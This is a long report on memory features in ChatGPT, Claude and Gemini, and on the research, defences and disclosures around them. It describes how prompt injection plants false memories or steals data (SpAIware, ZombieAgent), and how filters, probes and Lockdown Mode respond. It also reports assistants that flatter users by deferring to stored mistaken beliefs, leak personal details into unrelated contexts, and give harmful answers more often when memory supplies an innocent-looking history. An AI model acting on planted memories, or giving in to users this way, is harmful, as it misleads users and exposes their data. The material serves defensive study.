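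This weakness may help explain why, on attacks phrased as facts or polite requests, the middle level still let through at least 70% of planted entries with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and brought little or no improvement with DeepSeek.

The strictest level uses seven scores. One measures whether the entry could do harm, for example by redirecting messages, and a bad score there is enough for rejection. If the entry passes, a second language model checks the scores and the information about the source for signs that the entry has manipulated the first model. This level let through an average of 15% of planted entries with the same three models, but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

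### Checks at retrieval and use

AM-Sentry checks memories again after retrieval. It drops entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or come from an untrusted source and make claims it can't verify. It also drops instructions unless they come from a trusted source, on the principle that memories are data rather than commands.

With the strictest write policy and this check together, fewer than 12% of attacks on average changed the agent's behaviour with the three larger models, compared with about 20% with Llama. Without any defence, the average across all four models was about 60%. On a simulated working week that included changed deadlines, the defences lowered the agent A-Mem's score for matching the correct answers by no more than about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, though with Llama they also blocked useful memories.

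AM-Sentry is the most complete defence in these papers, but Torres and colleagues tested it only against attackers who didn't know about it. They also chose the weights in its formulas by intuition. In the other study, the adapted attack undid much of the long warning's effect on Kimi, so the 12% figure is probably too optimistic against a determined attacker.

A simple instruction to distrust memories isn't enough. Claude's system prompt, as Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed it, warns that the user's memories may be malicious and tells the model to ignore suspicious ones. Claude resisted best in the agent tests, and it openly refused the planted instruction in 49 of 200 sessions, while no other model did so more than 12 times. But it still acted on most of the planted action memories in related sessions. Treating memories as data also doesn't protect against false facts.

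Retrieving fewer memories is an easier precaution. When embedding search fetched the 15 nearest entries, it brought false preferences and beliefs into 34–44% of unrelated conversations. Fetching five cut that to 3–6%, but the false entries still reached at least 90% of related conversations. Fetching fewer entries made almost no difference for planted instructions about an agent's actions.

Project boundaries also limit retrieval. With ChatGPT's *project-only memory*, chats in a project can refer to each other but not to anything outside it, and chats outside can't refer to the project. An entry planted while someone reads supplier contracts in such a project shouldn't affect a chat outside it about a family holiday. Claude still offers this separation, but no longer by default.

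This protection is weaker than it looks, because planted memories do most of their harm in sessions on a related subject, which are likely to be in the same project. It would help most against planted instructions about an agent's actions, which embedding search retrieves in sessions on almost any subject.

### Detectors that read activations

A language model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from these activations whether a document contained an attack on memory. A developer could in principle run a probe when the model reads a document or a retrieved memory, but the researchers tested only documents.

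They trained the probes on 125 clean documents and 250 poisoned examples made from the same number of documents. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random poisoned document higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best probe scored about 0.95 to 0.99 on each of six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The probes worked almost equally well wherever the instruction appeared in the document.

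A probe trained on one model didn't transfer directly to another. After the researchers mathematically aligned the two models' activations, AUROC across models reached 0.74–0.85. A company with its own model can train a probe on it directly, without this alignment step. Customers who only have access to ChatGPT or Claude through a website can't see the activations.

AUROC doesn't give the false-alarm rate at the setting a company would use. The results also suggest that probes detect the attack's wording rather than its success, because GPT-OSS-20B never stored a false memory in 250 tests, yet probes on it were among the best at spotting poisoned documents. Detecting the wording would still be useful as an alarm, but a probe trained on hidden instructions might miss a plausible false fact, just as the filters do.

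### What users can see

ChatGPT's memory summary is incomplete. OpenAI says it may omit something that is less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from a source that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A user who finds nothing strange in the summary therefore can't be sure that no memory was planted. The Sources item under a reply can help trace odd advice, but it may not show everything that influenced the reply either.

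Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. This is worth trying, but a planted memory might affect that answer too.

Some of the controls in the summary are weaker than they sound. "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to something but doesn't delete its source. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes what the summary shows but leaves past chats in place. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, so a false claim could come back.

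Claude's memory is easier to inspect because, according to Anthropic, its editable topic files contain everything Claude remembers about the user. A correction applies to every later conversation. Individual entries are easier to find than they were in Claude's older daily summary, but deleting a chat no longer removes the entries made from it.

Owners of an organisation's Claude account can't view or edit a member's individual memories, and the audit log doesn't record members' changes to them. Data exports do include memory entries, so a security team could look for a planted entry there.

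Gemini's new memory page also lets users edit and delete what it lists. But if a false claim is in an email and Gmail is connected, Gemini could presumably find the claim again after the user deletes it from the page.

### Cleaning up one entry in ChatGPT

Suppose the vegetarian from the earlier example uploaded the chilli recipe to ChatGPT, and its hidden line planted a preference for a certain brand of stock cube. ChatGPT saved the preference as a note under the old system, and the new system later added it to the memory summary. She also keeps a copy of the recipe in a connected Google Drive. Weeks later, she notices the brand on a shopping list.

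She starts with the Sources item under that reply, which may show that the claim came from the saved memory, the recipe chat or the file. If it doesn't, she can search her saved memories and old chats for the brand name.

Deleting the saved memory stops ChatGPT from using it, but the recipe chat still contains the claim. OpenAI tells users that to remove a saved memory, they should delete both the entry and the chat where they first shared the information. She never shared the claim herself, so she has to work out which chat it came from. She should also check archived chats and later conversations in which ChatGPT recommended the brand, since these contain the claim too.

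Next, she deletes the recipe from her ChatGPT library and from Google Drive. Disconnecting Drive instead would stop ChatGPT from reading the file there but wouldn't delete earlier chats that had used it. She corrects or deletes the line in the memory summary after removing the sources, because ChatGPT keeps updating the summary and could otherwise pick up the claim again.

The changes can take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. She can check the result by starting a new chat and asking for another shopping list. One clean answer wouldn't prove the entry is gone, because ChatGPT doesn't search its memory for every reply.

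Most people probably wouldn't finish this much work over a stock cube. Turning memory off is faster, but she would lose the true entry about her diet along with the false one. In Claude, she would edit the relevant topic and then delete the original chat so that chat search couldn't find it.

### Temporary and incognito chats

It is easier to keep a suspicious document away from memory in the first place. A temporary chat in ChatGPT doesn't create or update memories, but it can still use existing ones unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting. Someone who opens a temporary chat without that setting to get a fresh opinion may therefore get advice influenced by a planted memory.

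Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, and if memory is on, ChatGPT may then use its contents to personalise later replies. If a user saves the chat to keep a summary of a document, the document's contents, which had been isolated until then, could enter memory.

According to Anthropic, Claude's incognito chats don't use existing memories or add new ones, and Claude can't find these chats when it searches past conversations. Anthropic still keeps them for 30 days by default, but an organisation can set a longer period.

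Claude users can also turn memory off for a single chat. The chat stays in their history, though, and Anthropic says Claude can still find it when searching from another conversation. A hostile document discussed in that chat wouldn't create a memory entry, but a later search could retrieve its text or Claude's summary of it.

Neither kind of private chat stops an injection from working in the current session. A malicious document could still distort a summary or, if an outbound channel is open, leak what the user types. But an unpersonalised temporary chat prevents an attacker from accessing stored memories. The user has to choose it in advance, and someone who clicks a "Summarize with AI" button has little reason to.

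### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strictest protection is Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's connections to the outside world. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 for Enterprise and several other organisational plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*), and in June began extending it to personal accounts and smaller businesses.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so it doesn't send live requests to websites. It can't fetch images from the web, use deep research or agent mode, download files for analysis, or let code written in its Canvas editor access the network. On personal and small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to external services and actions in connected apps when these conflict with its protections.

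These limits should close the channels that SpAIware and ZombieAgent used, including the small leaks that remained possible after OpenAI's fix for SpAIware. In a June post, Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode's use of fixed rules to enforce its limits, instead of an AI system that an attacker could fool. He also pointed out that the mode's existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against determined attempts to steal data.

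Lockdown Mode doesn't stop ChatGPT from saving memories. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting leaves memory and file uploads unchanged, and that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still affect ChatGPT's answers. A file could therefore plant a memory while the setting is on, and a false memory can do harm even if no data is sent out.

The user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat, for example to look up a live train timetable. If ChatGPT then recalls a planted instruction to leak data, some of the channels that Lockdown Mode blocks may be open again. Someone who does this would be safer if they also kept memory off, or used an unpersonalised temporary chat whenever they turned Lockdown Mode off.

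Lockdown Mode has other gaps. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically disable every app, so administrators have to decide which ones are safe. It also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI has had to fix one reported flaw in the mode.

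## What can go wrong when nobody attacks the memory?

Accurate memories can still make an assistant's answers worse. Defences against planted memories don't help, because there is no false entry to block or delete. Pulipaka and colleagues, who study planted memories, treat this as a separate problem, in which an assistant uses a genuine memory where it doesn't belong or uses it to tell people what they already think. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had tested Claude's memory for harms of this kind before launch, and several research groups have since compared the same model with and without memory.

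### Agreeing with the user

Language models often agree with or flatter users who are wrong, which researchers call *sycophancy*. A model with memory may have a record of the user's opinion before the user says anything in a new conversation.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked the researchers' chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, giving the models either no context, a student's full conversations or that student's profile.

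The ten conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each one the forum's users had decided that the poster did. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't even suggest that the user had done something wrong. The table shows how often answers were sycophantic without context, and the change in percentage points with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
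|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. Jain and colleagues suspect this is because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer and the conversations did not. If they are right, developers could reduce the problem by rewording that instruction. Llama and Gemini also became more agreeable (by 15 and 9 points) after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, so some of the effect comes from having a lot of text in the context. GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic when given a memory profile, at least on these ten conflicts.

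### Why a memory can be worse than the conversation

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found a more specific cause. Their test has 598 questions on science, medicine and morality. For each one, language models wrote a conversation in which a user expresses a plausible but mistaken belief. The researchers then asked the question alone, after the whole conversation, or alongside memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly when they were asked alone, but answered with the user's mistaken belief when it had the conversation or memories.

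On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation. When given extracted memories instead, it switched 18.1% of the time with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the whole conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was far smaller on the science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2 switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and 2.6–3.7% with memories.

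The memory systems mostly recorded what the user said and left out the assistant's replies. If a user says that antibiotics cure colds and the assistant explains that they don't, a system that keeps only the user's side stores the belief without the correction. In the tests with Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the mistaken user (43.7%) or disagreed (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the correction, because the change of mind was then part of what the user had said.

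Bensal and colleagues got the best results by replacing Mem0's extracted memories with a summary of both sides of the conversation. This cut the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of remembering facts. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered the rate only to 26.5%. However, the summaries had no way of being updated, so contradictions would probably build up over a long history.

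Extraction explains only part of the effect, and calling something a memory also seems to make models give it more weight. When the researchers gave models the original conversation but introduced it with the wording they used for memories, the models switched their answers on 21.4% of moral questions, compared with 12.6% under plainer wording.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, also found less of a gap between memories and full conversations. Their questions have factual answers, but the user's history points to a wrong one, as when a user remembers learning at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of questions correctly with no history, 62% with the full dialogue, and 56–63% with seven memory systems, so the full dialogue did about as much damage as the memories.

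Better retrieval wouldn't solve this. In tests of three memory systems with a smaller model, about 61% of errors came after the system had found the information it needed. Telling DeepSeek to use memory only when appropriate helped it follow evidence that conflicted with a memory, but made it 13–21 points worse at using relevant memories. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered its scores on average, sometimes by more than 25 points.

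Xiang and colleagues also tested preferences that had changed. DeepSeek followed the outdated preference in 16% of cases when it had the full dialogue and in 41% when it used Mem0. If the vegetarian in the earlier example started eating fish, an assistant with this problem might keep leaving fish out of her dinners for months.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of memories about a user and a question that called for an objective answer. The median failure rate was about 97%. This is the most alarming figure on sycophancy, but it should be read with care because the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and a model failed a test if any one of its three answers was sycophantic. GPT-5.2, which did best, failed 59% of the tests by that standard but 36% when it had a single try.

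In a more informative control experiment, the researchers removed the memories and asked five of the models the same 200 questions. The average failure rate dropped to about 30%. Even that may be too high, because the language model grading the answers could still see the memories and may have marked an answer as sycophantic when it agreed with the user by coincidence. Memory clearly made these models more sycophantic on these questions, but the 97% figure doesn't measure how often people get sycophantic answers in ordinary use.

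### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

An update to the GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic in April 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI first let it draw on all of a user's past conversations. The update reached all users on 25 April, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

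The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of memory, user feedback and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed once they were combined. OpenAI gave the most detail about feedback, because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

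OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". It published no figures for either claim and didn't explain what the memory change was, so the episode is weak evidence that memory makes assistants more sycophantic. OpenAI was also poorly placed to notice such an effect, because none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. It has since promised to include sycophancy in its launch tests.

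The later experiments partly support OpenAI's caution. In the test by Jain and colleagues, GPT-5.1 didn't become more sycophantic when given a profile. In another experiment, GPT-5.2 became more sycophantic with third-party memory systems. Neither experiment used ChatGPT's own memory.

### Personal details in the wrong place

An assistant can also bring a memory into a conversation where it doesn't belong. *PersistBench* calls this cross-domain leakage, and tests it with 200 questions that a model should answer without using certain memories from other parts of the user's life. The median failure rate was 53%, again on cases chosen to be difficult and with three tries each. Rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. When the researchers swapped in random memories from other test cases, the rates for a smaller group of models fell from 4–60% to 2–20%, so the failures depended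 on particular pairings of memory and question.

Models often failed when a broad theme linked two unrelated subjects. The worst combination was memories about education affecting answers about health. Models also applied the user's characteristics to other people. For example, a user with diabetes who asks for a birthday cake recipe for a colleague might get one without sugar.

Retrieval causes part of the problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems return many entries even when a question has nothing to do with earlier conversations, and the model tends to use these irrelevant personal details. Stricter retrieval helps, but it also excludes useful memories. In *PersistBench*, raising the similarity threshold for including a memory reduced leakage from 50% to zero. It also raised the failure rate on questions where memory should have helped from 20% to 97%, which would make the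 feature nearly useless.

In an ordinary chat, the result may just be an odd or repetitive answer. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes tests of whether a system keeps returning to the same preference or mentions something private in an awkward setting. The consequences are more serious when the assistant can act. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that remembering a user as fast-moving, cost-conscious or tolerant of risk could change the settings an agent chose for its tools, including whether it kept logs or required approval. A user's preference for quick answers about recipes doesn't give an agent permission to skip checks before it changes a database.

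*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports that people who tell an assistant about a disability because one task requires it may then find that the assistant treats it as relevant to everything. Participants found it acceptable for the assistant to bring up the disability when it mattered to the task at hand, and more acceptable when the assistant explained where it had got the information.

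By that standard, a blanket rule about sensitive topics is too crude. Claude's default of not storing health information would prevent the unwanted reminders, but it would also make Claude forget that a user needs image descriptions. Some participants had set their own boundaries by using separate accounts or personas, which is a lot of work for the separation that starting a new chat used to provide.

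### When a harmless history excuses a harmful request

Memory can make an assistant less likely to refuse a harmful request by supplying an innocent explanation for it. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an assistant without memory refuses a harmful request, but an assistant that remembers the user's hiking trips treats the same request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions. The memories are true, and the user never offered them as an excuse.

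Guo and colleagues measured this with harmful questions from five existing safety tests, on subjects such as self-harm, abuse and financial crime. They used ten invented users with long, harmless conversation histories. Five memory systems processed those histories and supplied three memories with each question. For comparison, the same models answered the questions with the same general prompt but no information about the user. The table gives the percentage of questions that received a harmful answer, with the range across the five memory systems.

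| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 24.5–29.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1 | 26.8–29.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8 | 19.9–24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6 | 14.0–22.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0 | 21.4–30.9 |

Every combination of model and memory system gave harmful answers more often than the model without memory. The increase was steepest for DeepSeek's answers about self-harm, of which 1% were harmful without memory and between 20% and 40% with it. Rewriting harmful requests to suit each user's life and way of talking made the effect stronger.

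These models are old, and the experiment didn't include the companies' own memory systems or any extra safeguards around them. But the basic difficulty will remain, because a user's history sometimes ought to change the answer. A question about dangerous drug combinations is more likely to be innocent when a nurse asks it than when a stranger does, and an assistant that ignored this would be less useful. Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a step in which the model checks whether personal context is making a harmful request look legitimate.

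### Themes that build up over many sessions

People who are lonely or short of money may talk to an assistant about it every day. To test how this affects the assistant's answers, Guo and colleagues added conversations on a single theme to some of their users' histories. The themes were irritability, depression, disease, money worries and loneliness. For each theme, the researchers added five conversations to each of two users' histories, none of which contained anything harmful.

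The rate of harmful answers from GPT-4o then rose mainly when the question matched the theme. On other subjects it stayed about the same or fell. This is bad for a user in difficulty, because the model refuses less often on the subject that the user keeps returning to.

The experiment measures the assistant's answers, not their effect on readers. The worry is that a loop could form: someone expresses a bleak or delusional idea, the assistant stores it and later replies as though it were settled, and the user becomes more convinced. Each step is plausible, since about half the entries in the donated ChatGPT records were psychological and, in separate findings, models defer to stored beliefs. But none of these experiments followed real users to see whether their beliefs or moods changed.

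Memory isn't necessary for such a loop, either. Jain and colleagues cite a man who became convinced over a single 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. But memory could remove a natural interruption, because opening a new chat would no longer guarantee a reply from a model with no record of the idea.

### Lawsuits that name memory

Bereaved families have cited memory in lawsuits against OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in San Francisco. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. They say the features responsible include the model's sycophancy, its humanlike manner, and a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate details about their son.

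Seven more lawsuits followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. They too allege that OpenAI used persistent memory, displays of empathy and sycophantic replies to keep people engaged, and that this made them less safe.

These are allegations, and OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death. Its response to his parents' suit said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use. Even if a court accepted everything in the complaints, it would be hard to tell how much memory contributed, because the plaintiffs blame several features working together.

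The Raine complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his main lifeline, and that OpenAI therefore had information that should have led it to intervene. According to the complaint, the system used stored information in ways that deepened his dependence, but did not use it to protect him.

### Using memory to recognise danger

A warning sign may be visible only across several conversations. Someone might write about hopelessness on Monday and ask an ordinary-sounding question about medication on Thursday. Nothing in Thursday's question alone would suggest a risk to the assistant. Remembering Monday's conversation makes the question look more dangerous, the reverse of what happened with the hiker.

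In May 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT system that carries such context between conversations in what it calls safety summaries. OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If they are relative increases, a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 50 safe responses in 100 to 76, or from 10 to about 15.

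OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for including relevant safety information and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual error could lead ChatGPT to treat someone as suicidal or violent when they aren't. In everyday chats, people showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries, so the system doesn't seem to make ordinary conversations worse. All of these results come from OpenAI's own tests.

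Users can't opt out of this by turning off memory. OpenAI says on its help page that it still makes limited use of context for safety and security in rare, high-risk situations, and that this is separate from the personalisation settings. The same applies to temporary chats, apparently including unpersonalised ones.

There is a good argument for that exception, since a person in crisis might turn memory off or choose a temporary chat to avoid attention. But the exception also means that someone who wants to discuss a painful subject without leaving a record can't be sure that none is kept, and might decide not to discuss it at all.

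In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported discouraging results for a related protection, ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Outside testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Because the accounts were new, this didn't test whether ChatGPT can recognise danger that builds over weeks, but openly stated danger ought to be easier to catch.

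## What did the launches disclose beyond privacy controls?

When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launched or expanded memory, they nearly always told users what they could switch off, edit or delete. They said much less about safety testing. Only Anthropic's October 2025 launch came with a statement about tests for sycophancy. OpenAI published the only figures, with its June 2026 launch, and they measure how well ChatGPT remembers.

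The table shows whether each launch announcement described user controls, the handling of sensitive topics, tests for prompt injection, and tests for wellbeing or sycophancy, and whether it included results. Where an entry says "Not mentioned", the company may still have run tests that it never announced, or described them somewhere else. The entries for Anthropic's October 2025 launch come from news reports about its post.

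| Launch | User controls | Sensitive topics | Prompt injection tests | Wellbeing or sycophancy tests | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2024: saved memories | Yes | Steers ChatGPT away from saving health details unasked | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, apart from a line on bias | None |
| OpenAI, September 2024: wider release | Yes | Nothing new | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
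| OpenAI, April 2025: all past chats | Yes | Nothing new | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| OpenAI, June 2025: free users | Yes | Nothing new | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| OpenAI, January 2026: better search of old chats | Sources shown with answers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| OpenAI, June 2026: new version of dreaming | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Recall, preferences, staying current |
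| Anthropic, September 2025: workplace plans | Yes | Designed to avoid them | Not mentioned | Promises more testing in general | None |
| Anthropic, October 2025: Max and Pro plans | Yes | Included in the testing | Not mentioned in the reports | Yes | None in the reports |
| Anthropic, August 2026: one memory for chat and Cowork | Yes | Detailed rules | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Google, August 2025: past chats | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
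| Google, January 2026: Personal Intelligence | Yes | Avoids unprompted assumptions | Mentions work on resistance, but no test | Not mentioned, but lists cases of over-personalisation | None |

From September 2024 to June 2025, OpenAI added short updates to the top of its original post. The post's only passage on safety is still the two sentences OpenAI wrote for the first test, when ChatGPT could save notes but couldn't yet draw on past chats.

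### What the controls are for

Most of the controls deal with what data a company keeps and how it may reuse that data. In August 2025, Google introduced Gemini's memory of past chats together with Temporary Chats, which it keeps for up to 72 hours, and a renamed setting that lets it use a sample of people's uploads to improve its services. Google's announcement covers what happens to people's files, but not whether Gemini's advice might get worse once it knows them.

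OpenAI's 2024 post has a similar emphasis. It explains how to delete a memory and says that OpenAI may train on memories unless the user opts out. OpenAI also promised that GPTs, the custom versions of ChatGPT that users can build, would each have a separate memory that the builder couldn't see. That separation might also have stopped a memory planted in one GPT from reaching the others, but the post mentions only the privacy benefit and the inconvenience of repeating information.

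The January 2026 expansion made ChatGPT better at finding specific details in old chats. According to the release note quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*, any old chat that ChatGPT used would appear as a source the user could open. This helps users trace odd advice as well as control their privacy.

### Sensitive topics

All three companies have announced rules about sensitive information, but the rules apply at different steps. OpenAI's rule from February 2024 was meant to keep ChatGPT from saving details such as health information unless the user asked. Google's rule for Personal Intelligence covers how Gemini uses the data. Woodward writes that Gemini is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive data such as health, though it will discuss the data if the user asks. The data stays in the user's email and photos, where Gemini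 can still find it.

Anthropic's rules on sensitive topics in memory have changed. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote only that it had designed memory to be useful at work while avoiding sensitive conversations and topics. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses the instructions that Claude received along with memory that October. Claude was to ignore sensitive attributes unless the user asked for them or Claude needed them to answer safely. Those instructions limited how Claude used sensitive information, whereas the August 2026 rule keeps such topics from being saved to memory unless the user switches them on.

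The difference could matter if someone hijacks the assistant. Suppose a user has mentioned that she has type 2 diabetes, and an attacker later uses a malicious web page to try to steal what the assistant knows about her. If a rule about writing to memory has worked, there is no entry about her diabetes to steal. With a rule about use, the attacker could still obtain that information from memory, even if the assistant never brings it up in conversation.

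The August 2026 post also lists things that Claude doesn't store even for users who have switched on sensitive topics, including government identification numbers, criminal history, immigration status and anything that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic says Claude will tell users when it can't save something for this reason. The sensitive topics setting applies only from the time users switch it on, so Claude doesn't search old chats for health details.

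Ordinary software can recognise many identification numbers by their format, but a criminal record has no set format, so a model presumably has to decide whether a sentence describes one, and it will sometimes be wrong. The post doesn't mention any test of how often Claude follows these rules.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a rule like this can fail. Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of about a third of the ChatGPT users they studied, though some of those users may have asked ChatGPT to save it.

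### One sentence about prompt injection

Google's January 2026 launch is the only one in the table that came with a mention of prompt injection. In a paragraph mostly about encryption, Venkatachary writes that Google has worked to increase resistance to prompt injections. The paper gives very little detail for a system that reads people's email. It doesn't describe that work or the attacks Google tried, or give the share of attacks that still succeed.

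OpenAI and Google already knew about planted memories, because Rehberger had reported them to both companies in 2024. Even so, OpenAI discussed only usefulness and settings when it announced the April 2025 update, which let ChatGPT draw on all past conversations. In principle, the update also meant that a chat in which ChatGPT had read a hostile document could now influence later chats without a saved note.

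Companies have a good reason to say little, because details help attackers. OpenAI gives this reason in the system card (a developer's published report on safety testing) for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. But a company can evidently publish its success rate without revealing the attacks, since the same card reports how often the agent resisted four kinds of injection and doesn't explain how to carry any of them out.

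### Why ChatGPT agent launched without memory

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) also contains the plainest statement linking memory to prompt injection. OpenAI turned memory off in the agent at its launch on 17 July 2025 to reduce the risk that attackers would use prompt injection to steal data from memory. The card lists this protection alongside safety training, automated filters, requests for the user's confirmation and limits on the terminal's network access.

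OpenAI said it was worried about data theft. The card doesn't discuss prompt injections that write false memories, although turning memory off presumably prevented those too. In terms of Willison's lethal trifecta, OpenAI removed some of the private data but not all of it, because the agent could still open a connected Google Drive or a website where the user was logged in.

The card's test results help explain the caution. The table shows how often the agent resisted attacks in its visual browser, with corresponding figures for Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, running the o3 model.

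| Type of attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 89% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Stealing data that the agent would first have to fetch | 67% | 75% |

The new agent was better than Operator at ignoring stray instructions but slightly worse at resisting theft. In a text-only browser, it ignored 99.5% of malicious or irrelevant instructions, though OpenAI generated those examples synthetically. All these figures are for the model without the product's filters and confirmations, so real attacks on the product should have succeeded less often.

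ChatGPT's saved memories went into the context at the start of each session, so the middle row is the closest guide to what memory would have exposed. In that test, the model alone failed to protect data in its context 22% of the time, which is too often for a context that also holds a user's accumulated personal details.

Ordinary ChatGPT had kept its memory, even though it could also browse the web. OpenAI said it was stricter with the agent because the agent could use more tools at once, so an injection might do more damage. This is a fair point, but ordinary ChatGPT carried the same kind of risk to a lesser degree. The SpAIware attack had already leaked conversations from it, and four months after the agent's launch Tenable published another attack on ChatGPT's memory.

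OpenAI wrote that it might revisit its decision to leave memory off in the agent. The newest entry in the agent's release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), is from 8 August 2025, when the agent reached the Enterprise and Edu plans. It doesn't mention memory. A reader can't tell from these notes alone whether OpenAI has since turned memory on or, if it has, why it considered that safe.

### Dots

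In September 2026 OpenAI launched agents called Dots. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, OpenAI says they can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, among other tasks. A dot is always on and takes continuing responsibility for a job, so it presumably has to keep some record of it from one day to the next.

On launch day, OpenAI published *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), a safety page that describes each dot as having its own computer and working across the apps the user connects. The page has headings for a protected workspace, secure sign-ins, rules set by the user and a separate check before a dot acts. None of the headings names memory, though one covers control of the user's information.

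A separate check on a dot's actions could be a useful defence against planted memories, because it can work without tracing what prompted an action. If a planted entry makes a dot add $10 to every payment, a checker that compares the rent payment with the bill might catch the extra charge. It would be less likely to catch a false fact that only changes the dot's advice, such as that a certain hotel is the user's favourite.

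### Injection scores for newer models

OpenAI has published more about prompt injection in its models' system cards than in its memory announcements. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports on an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI attacked its models with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

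A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that resistance to indirect attacks had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training its models against GPT-Red's attacks. It has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models do so well on them.

This is real progress, and it should also make memories harder to plant. Most of the attacks in the earlier sections begin with the model following an instruction, and if it ignores the instruction, it usually writes nothing to memory. False statements that contain no instruction would still pose some risk, as would attacks on a background process, like Unit 42's.

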